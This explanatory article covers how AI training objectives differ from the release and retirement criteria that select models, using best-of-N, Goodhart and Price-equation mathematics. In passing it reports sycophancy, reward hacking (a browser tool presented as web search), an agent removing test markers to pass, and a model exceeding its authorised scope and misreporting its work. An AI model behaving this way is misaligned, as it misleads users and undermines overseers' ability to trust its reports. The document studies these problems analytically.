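# Training objectives and the criteria that decide which AI systems stay in use

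## What a model is trained on and what decides whether it is kept

An AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer starts with random weights, gives the program a task with a numerical score, and runs an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score. This process is called training, and the score is the training objective.

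A company makes many versions of a model, releases a few, and later withdraws those too. It bases these decisions on selection criteria, which include results on standard tests, users' reactions, revenue, safety checks and the law. None of these has to resemble the score used to adjust the model's weights during training. The distinction matters for predicting how AI systems will behave, because a trait that training never rewarded can still become common if companies keep the versions that happen to have it.

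### What each training objective scores

Language models, which read and write text, are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If p was 0.5, the loss is 0.69; if p was 0.01, the loss is 4.61. The training algorithm then computes the gradient, which gives for each weight how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text produces a model with broad knowledge of language and facts. But the loss measures only how well the model predicts the text. If the text repeats a popular falsehood, the falsehood is the right prediction, and more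 questions, as on an exam paper, are as good a continuation of a question as its answer.

Fine-tuning on example answers applies the same loss to prompts paired with answers that somebody considers good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes how the company updates ChatGPT, humans or existing models write these answers. The objective scores how closely an answer matches the example, token by token. An equally good answer in different words therefore scores poorly, while an answer that matches the example except for one wrong digit scores almost as well as an exact match.

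In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own response to a prompt instead of imitating an example. The response receives a rating, and the algorithm changes the weights to make highly rated responses more probable. In reinforcement learning from human ratings, people compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict these picks, usually assuming that the probability of people picking response A over response B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the reward model's score. The developer then trains the language model to write responses with higher r.

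This objective measures what a particular group of raters liked on reading. It leaves out whether claims the raters couldn't check were true, what happened to users who acted on them, and the preferences of everyone who did no rating. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, points out that a few thousand people supply the ratings for models that serve billions, and describes raters who split 60 to 40 in favour of direct answers over answers with careful caveats. Under the formula above, that split corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. An algorithm that only maximises the score will produce direct answers nearly always, rather than 60 percent of the time. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, which softens the effect. The arithmetic is correct, but the example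 is not enough to support the claim, part of Gârbacea's argument for personalised models, that averaged preferences suit almost nobody.

With verifiable rewards, a program replaces the raters, so the model has nobody to flatter. The program compares the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests and returns the share that pass, so nine passes out of ten earn 0.9. The reward does not reflect anything the program does not check, such as whether the code is readable or secure, or whether a correct final answer came from valid reasoning.

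A current chatbot has usually been through all of this, and its reinforcement learning combines several signals. OpenAI's 2025 list included correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its Model Spec (the company's published rules for how its models should behave) and whether users like the answers. OpenAI wrote that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. Revenue, leaderboard rank and the cost of running the model are not on the list, though it ends in "and so on" and may be incomplete. All three affect whether a company releases a model.

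### From many runs to one model in use

Training starts with a long run of next-token prediction, called pretraining, followed by shorter rounds of other kinds of training, called post-training. Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists the same two stages for Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026. Developers make many versions of a model during post-training. Between May 2024 and May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. For each update, it tested many small adjustments to the training process separately before combining them into a single candidate. Much of the selection therefore happens before there is a model to release. It also happens one adjustment at a time, although adjustments that look good separately can behave differently together.

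OpenAI described in 2025 how it then tested a candidate model. Staff ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and treated the results as a proxy for how useful the model would be. Experts on the staff also talked to the model, in what OpenAI informally called "vibe checks". Safety evaluations tested whether the model would help a malicious user do harm and how it handled high-stakes subjects such as suicide. For the most advanced models, these evaluations also covered cyberattacks and biological weapons, and included red teaming, in which testers attack the model on purpose. Finally, OpenAI ran small A/B tests, in which it gave a few users the new version and compared the versions by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

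Among these checks, the safety evaluations could block a launch outright, which makes them a threshold criterion, meaning a test that a system passes or fails. Evaluations of hallucination (confident invention) and deception were mostly used to track progress and did not block launches. OpenAI weighed the remaining evidence, and in April 2025 it decided to release an update that it withdrew within days for sycophancy, meaning that the model told users what pleased them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI then promised to treat such behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. This account comes from the company itself, after an embarrassment, and nobody outside can confirm that every release followed the procedure. Still, OpenAI admits things in it that a company would rather not publish, including that it had no release test for sycophancy.

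By 2026 OpenAI had added a check between the fixed question set and the live trial. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the method. OpenAI takes recent conversations, strips them of identifying details, deletes the old model's reply and has the candidate write a new one. Staff then count how often the new replies go wrong. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations and compared the predicted rates of bad behaviour with the rates after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or 6.7; the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. For behaviours whose frequency changed substantially with a new model, the method predicted better than the deliberately difficult prompts OpenAI was using for launch decisions. It cannot measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000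 messages, including rare but catastrophic failures.

Release has also broken up into stages. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for models that could cause severe harm. Reaching that level raised the standard that the safeguards had to meet but did not disqualify the model. OpenAI delayed parts of development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then planned to open the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first. It was judging the model's weights, filters, monitoring and access rules as a package. The stages began inside the company. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra-based models had to pass alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions)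 and a period of restricted use before staff in general could use them as coding agents.

A developer may release a model with known misbehaviour if that misbehaviour stays below its threshold. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) records increases in certain misaligned behaviours, including overly independent action when the model operates a computer, but says none was large enough to affect the deployment assessment. Anthropic released the model. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports, it fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what work it had done. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. Outsiders may also influence release decisions. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) reports that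 GPT-5.6 became public in July 2026 after a review by the US government.

Once people are using a model, it starts to affect its successors. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card lists information that users provide among the sources of training data, and a model already in service can write example answers used to train a later one. Developers often retire models for reasons that have little to do with their behaviour. OpenAI generally withdraws models two generations old from ChatGPT to free computing capacity, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-5.6」終了予告にユーザー反発* (2026), a Japanese report on the plan to remove GPT-5.6 that December. Some users objected that GPT-5.6 was the best model they had used and talked of cancelling their subscriptions. API customers usually get six months' notice, and TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026) notes that customers' fine-tuned versions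 of a retiring model stop working on the same day as the model itself.

It is hard to isolate how much deployment decisions matter, apart from training, in chatbots because no company publishes what would have happened had it released every version. *Train Often, Deploy Selectively* (2026) tested a deployment rule on forecasting models for cryptocurrency markets. The rule held each newly trained version for a week and let it replace the one in use only if it had done well on the new data. It promoted 114 of 528 proposed versions. Compared with promoting every version after the same week's wait, the rule lowered the average loss by 0.0755 percent and did better in 13 of 22 weeks in one period and 21 of 26 in the other. The gain is tiny, but it came from choosing which weights to use after training had finished.

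### Where training ends and selection begins

A training objective is the loss or reward whose gradient changes a model's weights. A selection criterion determines which models are released, kept, copied or retired, after or between training runs. A signal is part of training if an algorithm uses it to compute a change in the weights, and part of selection if it only determines which existing sets of weights are kept.

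Reinforcement learning also changes a model through gradients, even though it involves trying things and favouring what scores well. A reward such as the number of tests passed has no gradient of its own, so the algorithm estimates one from sampled responses. For a response y with reward R(y), the gradient of the average reward equals the average of R(y) · ∇log p(y), where p(y) is the probability that the model gives to that response and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. Each sampled response therefore pushes the weights towards making that response more likely, in proportion to its reward. The algorithm compares responses and adjusts the weights of the model that produced them. Similarly, when a developer has the model write 64 answers to a question and fine-tunes it on the best one, the selection is among answers, and a gradient then changes the model.

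Early stopping is a form of selection. During a run, the developer saves a copy of the weights at intervals and measures each copy's loss on text kept out of training. Suppose this loss falls to 1.92 after 40,000 steps, then rises to 1.97 by 60,000 because the model has begun to memorise its training text. The developer keeps the copy from step 40,000. Even if the held-out loss uses the same formula as the training loss, it is a selection criterion, because the developer uses it to choose among the saved copies and never updates the weights with gradients from the held-out text.

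Choosing hyperparameters, the settings a developer fixes before a training run (such as the size of each step), is also a form of selection. A developer might train with twenty settings, compare the results, and keep one. The distinction between selection and training is less clear when the setting is part of the training objective. Suppose trial users prefer versions trained with more weight on user approval, and the developer raises that weight for the next run. The trial result is a selection criterion, but it has led the developer to change the next model's training objective. The two processes still differ in how much information they provide. Choosing one of twenty settings provides at most 4.3 bits of information, whereas training on approval directly would provide a correction for every rated response.

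User ratings can be a selection criterion or part of the training objective, depending on how they are used. When OpenAI compares two versions by their thumbs-up rates and releases the one with the higher rate, the ratings are a selection criterion. The April 2025 update also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal, which made the ratings part of the training objective. A click collected on one version may help decide whether that version is kept and later help train its successor.

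Safety tests can also end up being used for training. A held-out check is a test used to accept or reject a model but never to train it. OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to talk it out of its refusals, and half of them came from an attacking model that had produced none of the training data. A high score against a familiar attacker might only reflect practice with that attacker, so the held-out half tests whether the refusals hold against a new one.

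A held-out check is harder to keep separate from training once it has found a problem. SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, received early access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and reported four days later that a variant without the outer layer of filters rarely refused requests on one of its misuse tests. It received updated configurations on 6 November, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) records that an updated variant refused every such request. If OpenAI achieved this by further training on refusals, the finding became a training signal and the second result is weaker evidence than the first. OpenAI may instead have changed only the instructions or filters around the model, which would have left its weights unchanged.

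### Problems that resemble the gap

Suppose a company trains a coding assistant to maximise the share of software tests passed, makes eight versions and releases the one that trial users rate highest. A version that explains its work confidently may win, even though training never rewarded explanations. The selection criterion can differ from the training objective in this way even if the reward is perfect.

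A badly specified reward is a fault within training. If the tests miss a case, a coding assistant can get full marks with code that works only on the inputs tested, even if the company trains only one version. OpenAI found a similar problem in GPT-5.1, which used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search, an example of reward hacking. Matching the selection criterion to the training objective would not fix this, because if a company chose its assistant by the same faulty tests, both would be wrong in the same way.

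A model can also learn the wrong goal even when every reward in training was correct. If every training project came with correct tests, "make the tests pass" and "make the program work" earned identical rewards, and the model could have acquired either aim. The difference shows only when a customer's project contains a mistaken test and the assistant breaks a working program to satisfy it. To tell this fault from a badly specified reward, one can check the training record for rewards given to behaviour that the designers would have rejected. If there are any, the reward was badly specified. If there are none and the model still pursues the wrong thing in new circumstances, the goal generalised wrongly.

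The data a model receives in use can also differ from its training data. An assistant trained mostly on one programming language may do poor work when customers use another, even if nothing is wrong with its reward, its goal or the way the company chose it. Engineers can monitor this change separately from selection. The factory control system in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) tests several model variants on past data and advances only the best scorer at each stage. It separately uses two statistical measures to compare incoming sensor readings with those in the training data. OpenAI made a similar separation for its simulated conversations, comparing predictions from recent prompts with predictions from prompts that users sent after the launch. Much of the error, and most of the extreme error, came from imperfect simulation. The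 change in prompts is still a concern because a launch can cause it. People ask for different things once a new model can do more, but the company has already chosen that model based on their earlier requests.

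## How choosing among trained models changes behaviour: the mathematics

### Why the candidates differ

A company's choice among candidate models affects behaviour only if the candidates behave differently. They often do, even when they share a design, training data and a test score. A number called the random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training data, so the same procedure run with a different seed produces different final weights.

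Developers commonly treated models with equal scores on held-out data as interchangeable. Alex D'Amour, a researcher at Google, and colleagues argued against this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They called a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Details such as the random seed then determine which of those models a developer gets.

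In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), D'Amour and Heller describe an experiment in which researchers trained fifty image classifiers, programs that name the object in a photograph, differing only in their random seed. All fifty scored close to 75.9 percent on the standard test. The researchers then tested them on photographs that were blurred, pixelated, or altered in contrast or brightness. Scores on some of these tests varied by orders of magnitude more than on the standard one. A model that did well on one kind of altered photograph did not necessarily do well on another.

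Models meant as precursors to medical tools also varied with the random seed. Some detected eye disease from photographs of the retina, and their accuracy varied more between seeds on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the ordinary test. Models for skin conditions had steady overall accuracy, but their accuracy on particular skin types varied. In language models, the seed affected how much a model relied on associations between gender and occupation. The ordinary test gave no reason to prefer one of these models to another, so a hospital that relied on it would have got a better or worse medical model by luck.

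Later work on language models mostly agrees. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, found that small safety-trained models with different pretraining seeds refuse different prompts, and that the choice of training data affects how often a model refuses more than which prompts it refuses. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained small language models at five sizes with nine new seeds each, and identified some runs as outliers. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives an example of two fine-tuned models that are each right 60 percent of the time but whose predictions overlap on only 20 percent of cases. Two models with that accuracy must both be right on at least 20 percent of cases, so this is the greatest disagreement possible, and probably more an illustration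 than a typical result.

Some evidence suggests that the seed matters less in larger models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much next-token probabilities differed between models trained with different seeds. The models became more alike early in training and then less alike. Late in training, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smaller ones did not. Even so, the models agreed less on rare words and content words than on common words and grammatical ones. A company's candidates also differ in more than the seed, and any adjustment to their training can change behaviours that the company's tests do not cover.

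### Keeping the best of N

In best-of-N selection, a developer trains N candidate models, scores them on a metric and keeps the highest scorer. The effect of this selection on an unmeasured trait, such as flattery, depends on how the trait and the score vary together across the candidates.

Let T be a candidate's flattery rate, the share of replies in which it praises work that does not deserve it. Let z be its score on the metric, counted in standard deviations above the average candidate (the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread around an average). Assume that score and flattery are jointly normal. Each then follows a bell curve, and among candidates with the same score flattery also follows a bell curve, whose centre moves in a straight line as the score rises. In that case

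T = T̄ + r · σ · z + e

where T̄ is the average flattery rate of all candidates, σ is its standard deviation and r is the correlation between flattery and the score, which lies between −1 and 1. The last term, e, is the part of flattery that has nothing to do with the score, and it averages zero. Because the developer chooses by score alone, e still averages zero for the winner. The winner's z is the largest of N draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If E_N is the average value of that largest draw, then

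average shift in T = r · σ · E_N.

For 27 candidates, E_N is about 2.0. Suppose the candidates flatter in 20 percent of replies on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with the metric, the winner will on average flatter in 24 percent of replies, which is 0.5 × 4 × 2.0 = 4 points above the candidates' average. The expected rate stays at 20 percent if the correlation is 0, and falls by 1.6 points to 18.4 percent if it is −0.2.

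A single choice can still go against the correlation. At a correlation of 0.5, the winner flatters more than the average candidate about 87 percent of the time. At −0.2, it still does so about a third of the time. At 0, the chance is even, and the winner's rate has the same 4-point spread as any other candidate's. Because the company then gives this one model to everybody, a chance difference between two candidates affects all users.

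The correlation does not have to be causal. A change in the training data might make answers both warmer and more accurate, and flattery would then rise under a metric that rewards only accuracy. The correlation that matters is the one among the developer's own candidates. If all 27 flatter at nearly the same rate, σ is close to zero and the choice hardly changes flattery, however much users enjoy it. A company makes the same kind of selection when it tests many private versions on a public leaderboard and publishes only the best one.

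### How strong selection can be

Making more candidates soon brings little extra effect.

| Candidates (N) | Expected top score (E_N), in standard deviations | Limit on information (log2 N), in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 3.0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.75 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.0 |

Going from 27 candidates to 1,000 takes 37 times as many training runs and moves an unmeasured trait only about 1.6 times as far.

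A choice between two equally likely options carries one bit of information, so choosing one model out of 27 carries at most log2 27, or about 4.75 bits. The chosen model can have a rare trait only if at least one of the 27 candidates has it, so its chance of having the trait is at most 27 times that of any single candidate. If one training run in a million produces a model that systematically lies about its own work, a company that picks the best of 27 will end up with such a model at most 27 times in a million, even if its metric rewards the lying. Selection on this scale therefore cannot build up a complicated behaviour that training hardly ever produces.

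Selection becomes stronger when developers repeat it. If each round's candidates descend from the previous winner, both the bits and the shifts add up. Ten rounds of 27 candidates allow up to 47.5 bits. With a correlation of 0.5, flattery moves by one standard deviation per round and by ten after ten rounds, if the new candidates vary as much as the old ones and the correlation holds. To match this in one round, the developer would need a winner 20 standard deviations above average on the metric, and no feasible number of candidates would include one.

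These calculations assume that successors inherit the whole shift. Animal breeders multiply the shift among the chosen parents by the heritability, the proportion of the variation that passes to offspring, and the same correction applies here. A selected model's flattery may result from the random seed used in its training. If the developer trains the successor from new random weights, that part of the shift disappears. If the developer starts from the selected model's weights or uses its answers as training examples, much of it may survive.

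A training recipe is easier to pass on, and choosing one can have a large effect even though the choice carries little information. If a company compares a model trained on thumbs-up clicks, like OpenAI's April 2025 update, with one trained without them, its choice to keep the first carries one bit. But if the company also keeps using the clicks as a reward, training will repeatedly push the weights of every later model towards replies that earn them. The log2 N limit on the information in a choice among N recipes does not limit how much training with the chosen recipe can change a model.

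### When the metric and the goal come apart

Developers usually treat a metric as a proxy for something they care about more, such as usefulness. According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, distinguishes four ways this can happen.

Regressional Goodhart results from noise. Suppose a company picks the highest scorer of 27 assistants after a one-week trial, and half of the variance in the trial scores comes from luck in who took part and what they asked. The winner scores about two standard deviations above average. On average, half of that lead is luck, so it would score only about one standard deviation above average in a second trial. The company still made a sensible choice, because the top scorer has the highest expected quality of the 27.

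In extremal Goodhart, selection goes beyond the range where the proxy tracked the goal. Among assistants whose answers run from 100 to 300 words, longer answers may be more useful because they leave out less. A company that repeatedly selects for length as a sign of thoroughness may end up with 1,500-word answers that users don't finish.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. A company might notice that the past models that wrote more code comments also made fewer errors, because careful training data produced both. It starts choosing releases by the number of comments. One team then instructs its candidate to comment every line, and the company releases that candidate, although it makes no fewer errors than before.

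Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. For example, a bank chooses its assistant using a published set of questions, and a supplier who wants the contract trains a model on them. The test used to separate good assistants from poor ones, but now the supplier who prepared for it most thoroughly wins the contract.

The best-of-N formula covers only the regressional case. Joint normality assumes that the metric and the goal keep the same straight-line relation however high the scores go, which rules out the extremal case. The pool of candidates is also fixed, so nobody has time to react to the metric. Under these conditions, choosing among more candidates keeps improving the goal on average, as long as its correlation with the metric is positive. In the other three cases, stronger selection can leave the goal unchanged or make it worse. A developer therefore needs to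 know which case applies before deciding whether to select harder, and cannot tell from the candidates' scores alone.

### Selection among models already in use

Once several assistants are on the market, users also select among them, by using some more and others less. George Price, an American population geneticist, published an equation in 1970 that separates the effect of such selection from the effect of changes within each assistant:

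w̄ · Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w · Δz)

Here z is an assistant's flattery rate, and w is its growth, the number of conversations it handles in the next period divided by the number it handles now. A bar and E both mark an average over current conversations. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and flattery, which is positive if the more flattering assistants grow faster. Δz is the change in an assistant's flattery rate, such as from retraining, and Δz̄ is the change in the average flattery rate users encounter.

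Suppose three assistants each handle a third of conversations, with flattery rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and growth of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Average growth is 1.0. The covariance is the average product of the deviations from the two means, or [(−0.2)(−0.1) + (0)(0) + (0.2)(0.1)]/3 = 0.0133. The average flattery rate therefore rises from 0.200 to 0.213, although no assistant has changed. The assistants now handle 26.7, 33.3 and 40 percent of conversations, and weighting their flattery rates by these shares gives the same average.

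Suppose that the developers also retrain all three assistants and cut each flattery rate by 0.02. The last term of the equation is then −0.02, and the average ends at 0.193, because selection has cancelled two-thirds of the effect of retraining. Each developer could truthfully report a drop of 0.02, although the average user would see a drop of only 0.007. If growth and retraining continue in the same way for a second period, the average falls to 0.186. Without any retraining, it would rise to 0.226 by then, and afterwards more slowly towards 0.3 as the most flattering assistant took over. Selection alone cannot raise the average above 0.3, because that is the most flattering assistant's rate.

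Best-of-N selection is an extreme case of the same equation, in which the winner has growth N and the others have growth 0. The covariance is then the winner's flattery rate minus the average rate of all N candidates.

Price's equation holds whatever caused the growth. The flattering assistant might have grown because it was free rather than because it flattered users. Forecasting with the equation requires assuming that the relation between growth and flattery will stay the same in later periods. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) lists the conditions that forecasts of this kind require when applied to lineages, meaning series of models that inherit weights, data or a training recipe. Lineages must differ in ways that their successors inherit, and developers must be more likely to copy or build on the successful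 ones. Success must depend on the performance of the whole model and not on which rivals are present, and what counts as success must stay roughly the same over the period.

Dalla Riva tested the theory on populations of very small language models, trained on translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Dante's *Commedia* and the *Communist Manifesto*. Selection lowered the average error weakly but persistently, and 96 percent of the changes fell within the theory's 95 percent range. Dalla Riva considers the theory's assumptions more plausible in such controlled populations than in commercial markets, and does not claim that the present market satisfies them.

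A market could violate these assumptions. A blunt assistant may attract users because all its rivals flatter, and lose this advantage when the rivals become blunt too. A developer who reads complaints about flattery may change the reward, and so change what training aims at. Dalla Riva considers such departures serious because they change where selection leads, whereas companies copying each other's methods may only speed selection up. The Price calculation above is therefore a reasonable way to account for one period, but extending it over years requires checking that the growth rates still hold.

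Dalla Riva also gives a reason to expect selection to favour abilities that next-token training neglects. A valid proof and an invalid one can look much alike token by token, so their training loss may be nearly the same, even though a mathematics test would score them very differently. Dalla Riva proves that a model can be optimal at next-token prediction and still miss distinctions that matter for evaluation. If companies keep the lineages that make those distinctions, the ability to make them can become common even though the original objective gave it little weight.

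### Repeated testing in simulation

In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated populations of models that evaluators test and copy over many generations. Each model has a set of "beliefs", Eicher's word for anything that influences its behaviour. Each belief has two numbers, the credit it earns on an alignment test and its true value to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it earns positive credit but has negative value, so the word implies no intention to deceive. A model's score F is the average credit of the beliefs that the test questions touch. A model's chance of becoming a parent in the next round is proportional to e^(βF), where β sets how strongly the score affects selection.

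In the simplest version, offspring are exact copies, and credit and value are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π, which is a quarter when ρ = 0 and zero when ρ = 1. Eicher ran the simulation 50 times at each setting of ρ. With ρ = 0, the final deceptive share averaged 0.347 and the mean true value was −0.028. With ρ = 1, the figures were zero and 0.398. Final test scores were about 0.39 to 0.43 at every setting, so an evaluator who looked only at scores could not have told these populations apart.

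The rise from 0.25 to 0.347 at zero correlation occurred because selection spread beliefs that earn credit, half of which were harmful from the start. Selection did not favour harmful beliefs over good ones, and the average true value stayed about the same, as the best-of-N formula predicts for a trait uncorrelated with the metric.

Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters: good beliefs that test well, nearly neutral beliefs that earn little credit, and harmful beliefs that test as well as the good ones. When the harmful cluster supplied 0.1 of the beliefs at the start, the deceptive share at the end was 0.318, which Eicher calls troubling. However, the deceptive share includes every belief with positive credit and negative value, whichever cluster it came from. Many beliefs in the neutral cluster probably meet that description, since their average value is only slightly above zero.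 The deceptive share at the start was therefore almost certainly higher than 0.1, and selection explains only part of the apparent tripling.

Stronger selection made little difference as long as offspring were exact copies. In the simplest version, the populations settled sooner, but the final deceptive share stayed between 0.190 and 0.214 at every selection strength (β) Eicher tried. The result changed when Eicher added mutation, which randomly replaces some of a model's beliefs and so keeps supplying the variation that repeated selection needs. Selection then mainly raised the test score. At β = 15, the mean score reached 0.962 with mutation and 0.698 without it, while the mean true value fell slightly as β increased, from −0.058 to −0.083.

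Changing the test between generations did not help by itself. When Eicher replaced questions to target common deceptive beliefs, the mean true value fell by 0.060 compared with a fixed test, and the score did not change significantly. Making the evaluator gradually better at telling good beliefs from harmful ones cut the deceptive share by 0.044, but it also lowered the score by 0.101. Eicher got the best result by changing the questions, improving the evaluator and allowing mutation together. The deceptive share fell by 0.087 and the true value rose by 0.122, with almost no change in the score. Eicher did not test these measures in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three are necessary.

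The simulation treats beliefs as separate items whose effects add up, and gives every model the same number of them. Real training changes many behaviours at once, and a developer who finds a harmful one can train against it directly instead of waiting for better-scoring models to replace the rest. Eicher's numbers therefore don't show how common harmful behaviour will be in real systems. The dependence on ρ is more believable, because it follows from the same arithmetic as best-of-N selection.

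### Searching harder for the wrong thing

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, prove what happens when a system searches for improvements under an evaluator that has the wrong target. Lo and Zhao, who have a separate model of humans and AI evolving together, start here from a simple biological setting. Individuals choose action a with probability f and action b otherwise. In each generation, a is the successful action with probability p and b with probability 1 − p, and only those who chose the successful action have offspring. The population grows fastest in the long run if f = p. If everyone always chose the likelier action, the whole population would die out the first time it failed. The growth lost with any other f is

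p · ln(p/f) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)),

which Lo and Zhao call growth regret.

In each generation, an agent creates n variants of its current behaviour. Each variant moves a random part of the way towards a target, and an evaluator keeps the one that comes closest. Learning then closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap. If the target is the true optimum p, more variants bring the agent there faster. Lo and Zhao then give the evaluator a target that differs from p. By the evaluator's measure, the agent improves exactly as fast as before, and more variants still speed it up. But its behaviour converges on the wrong target, so its true regret settles above zero and further search doesn't remove it.

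In one of Lo and Zhao's numerical examples, the true optimum is 0.60 and the agent starts at 0.40. Learning closes a tenth of the gap, and the agent tries one variant per generation, which closes at most half of it. If the evaluator aims at 0.55, regret by the evaluator's measure falls in the long run by more than half in each generation, while true regret falls from 0.081 to 0.005 and stays there. With a target of 0.20, the same search would raise true regret to 0.38. The final true regret depends on how far the target is from the true optimum, and extra variants only affect how soon the agent gets there. In Eicher's simulation without mutation, harder selection likewise mostly brought the same outcome sooner.

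The population can still recover, because Lo and Zhao assume that some individuals had the right behaviour from the start and never lose it. Those individuals have more offspring in the long run and eventually take over. When the evaluator aims at 0.55, the population's true regret then halves about every 68 generations. When it aims at 0.50, which is a larger error, the regret halves about every 17 generations because individuals with the right behaviour have a bigger advantage. Smaller errors in the evaluator's target do less damage, but the population takes longer to recover from them.

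Lo and Zhao also cite an existing system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which AI agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One descendant got a perfect score on a test meant to detect invented tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on. In the theorem, the evaluator's mistake stays constant and every variant moves towards its target, so the agent cannot tamper with the test as this one did.

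The recovery can happen in a market only if someone still offers a model with the right behaviour and buyers respond to what the models actually achieve. If all developers select with the same faulty test, there may be no such model left to spread. If users judge an answer by how it reads, the better model may gain users no faster than the others, even if it is available.

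## Benchmarks, leaderboards and test suites

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and a leaderboard ranks models by score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model. When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it included a chart showing that they scored higher than rival models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of whether a model can fix bugs in real software.

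Public scores influence several of the decisions that affect which models survive. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a clear lead on a leaderboard can settle which of several candidates of similar quality a developer releases. They add that benchmarks influence funding and the direction of research. Organisations also use leaderboards to compare models for their own purposes, according to Contrary Research, which writes for investors.

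Developers also use these scores in safety decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes software engineering skill as a key part of the "Medium" risk level for autonomous models in the company's Preparedness Framework. A high score could therefore both help sell a model and move it to a higher risk level.

### Turning votes into ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. The arena instead gives each model a rating R, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that model A beats model B is

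1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

The operator chooses the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, so a win against a strong opponent raises a rating more than a win against a weak one. Developers use the same formula, apart from the scale, to train reward models, but there it rates single answers instead of whole models. A model with a 17-point lead over another should win about 52 percent of the votes between them, and a model with a 100-point lead should win 64 percent.

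The method can rank models that voters have never compared directly. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, the formula implies that A would usually beat C. This works only if voters' preferences are consistent in that way, if a chain of comparisons connects all the models, and if the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. Singh and colleagues argued that some companies were violating the last condition.

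### Publishing the best of many variants

Singh and colleagues gathered data on about 2 million arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that companies could test unreleased models on the arena under aliases, without having to publish the results. They counted 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google in early 2025, shortly before Meta released its Llama 4 models. Meta had another 16 on the arena's image leaderboard. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the arena, and they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer votes than its rivals.

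As in any best-of-N selection, a company that publishes the best of several variants gains partly from luck in the votes and partly from voters' real preferences. New votes remove the gain from luck but not the gain from real preferences, and the published variant keeps whatever trait the voters liked.

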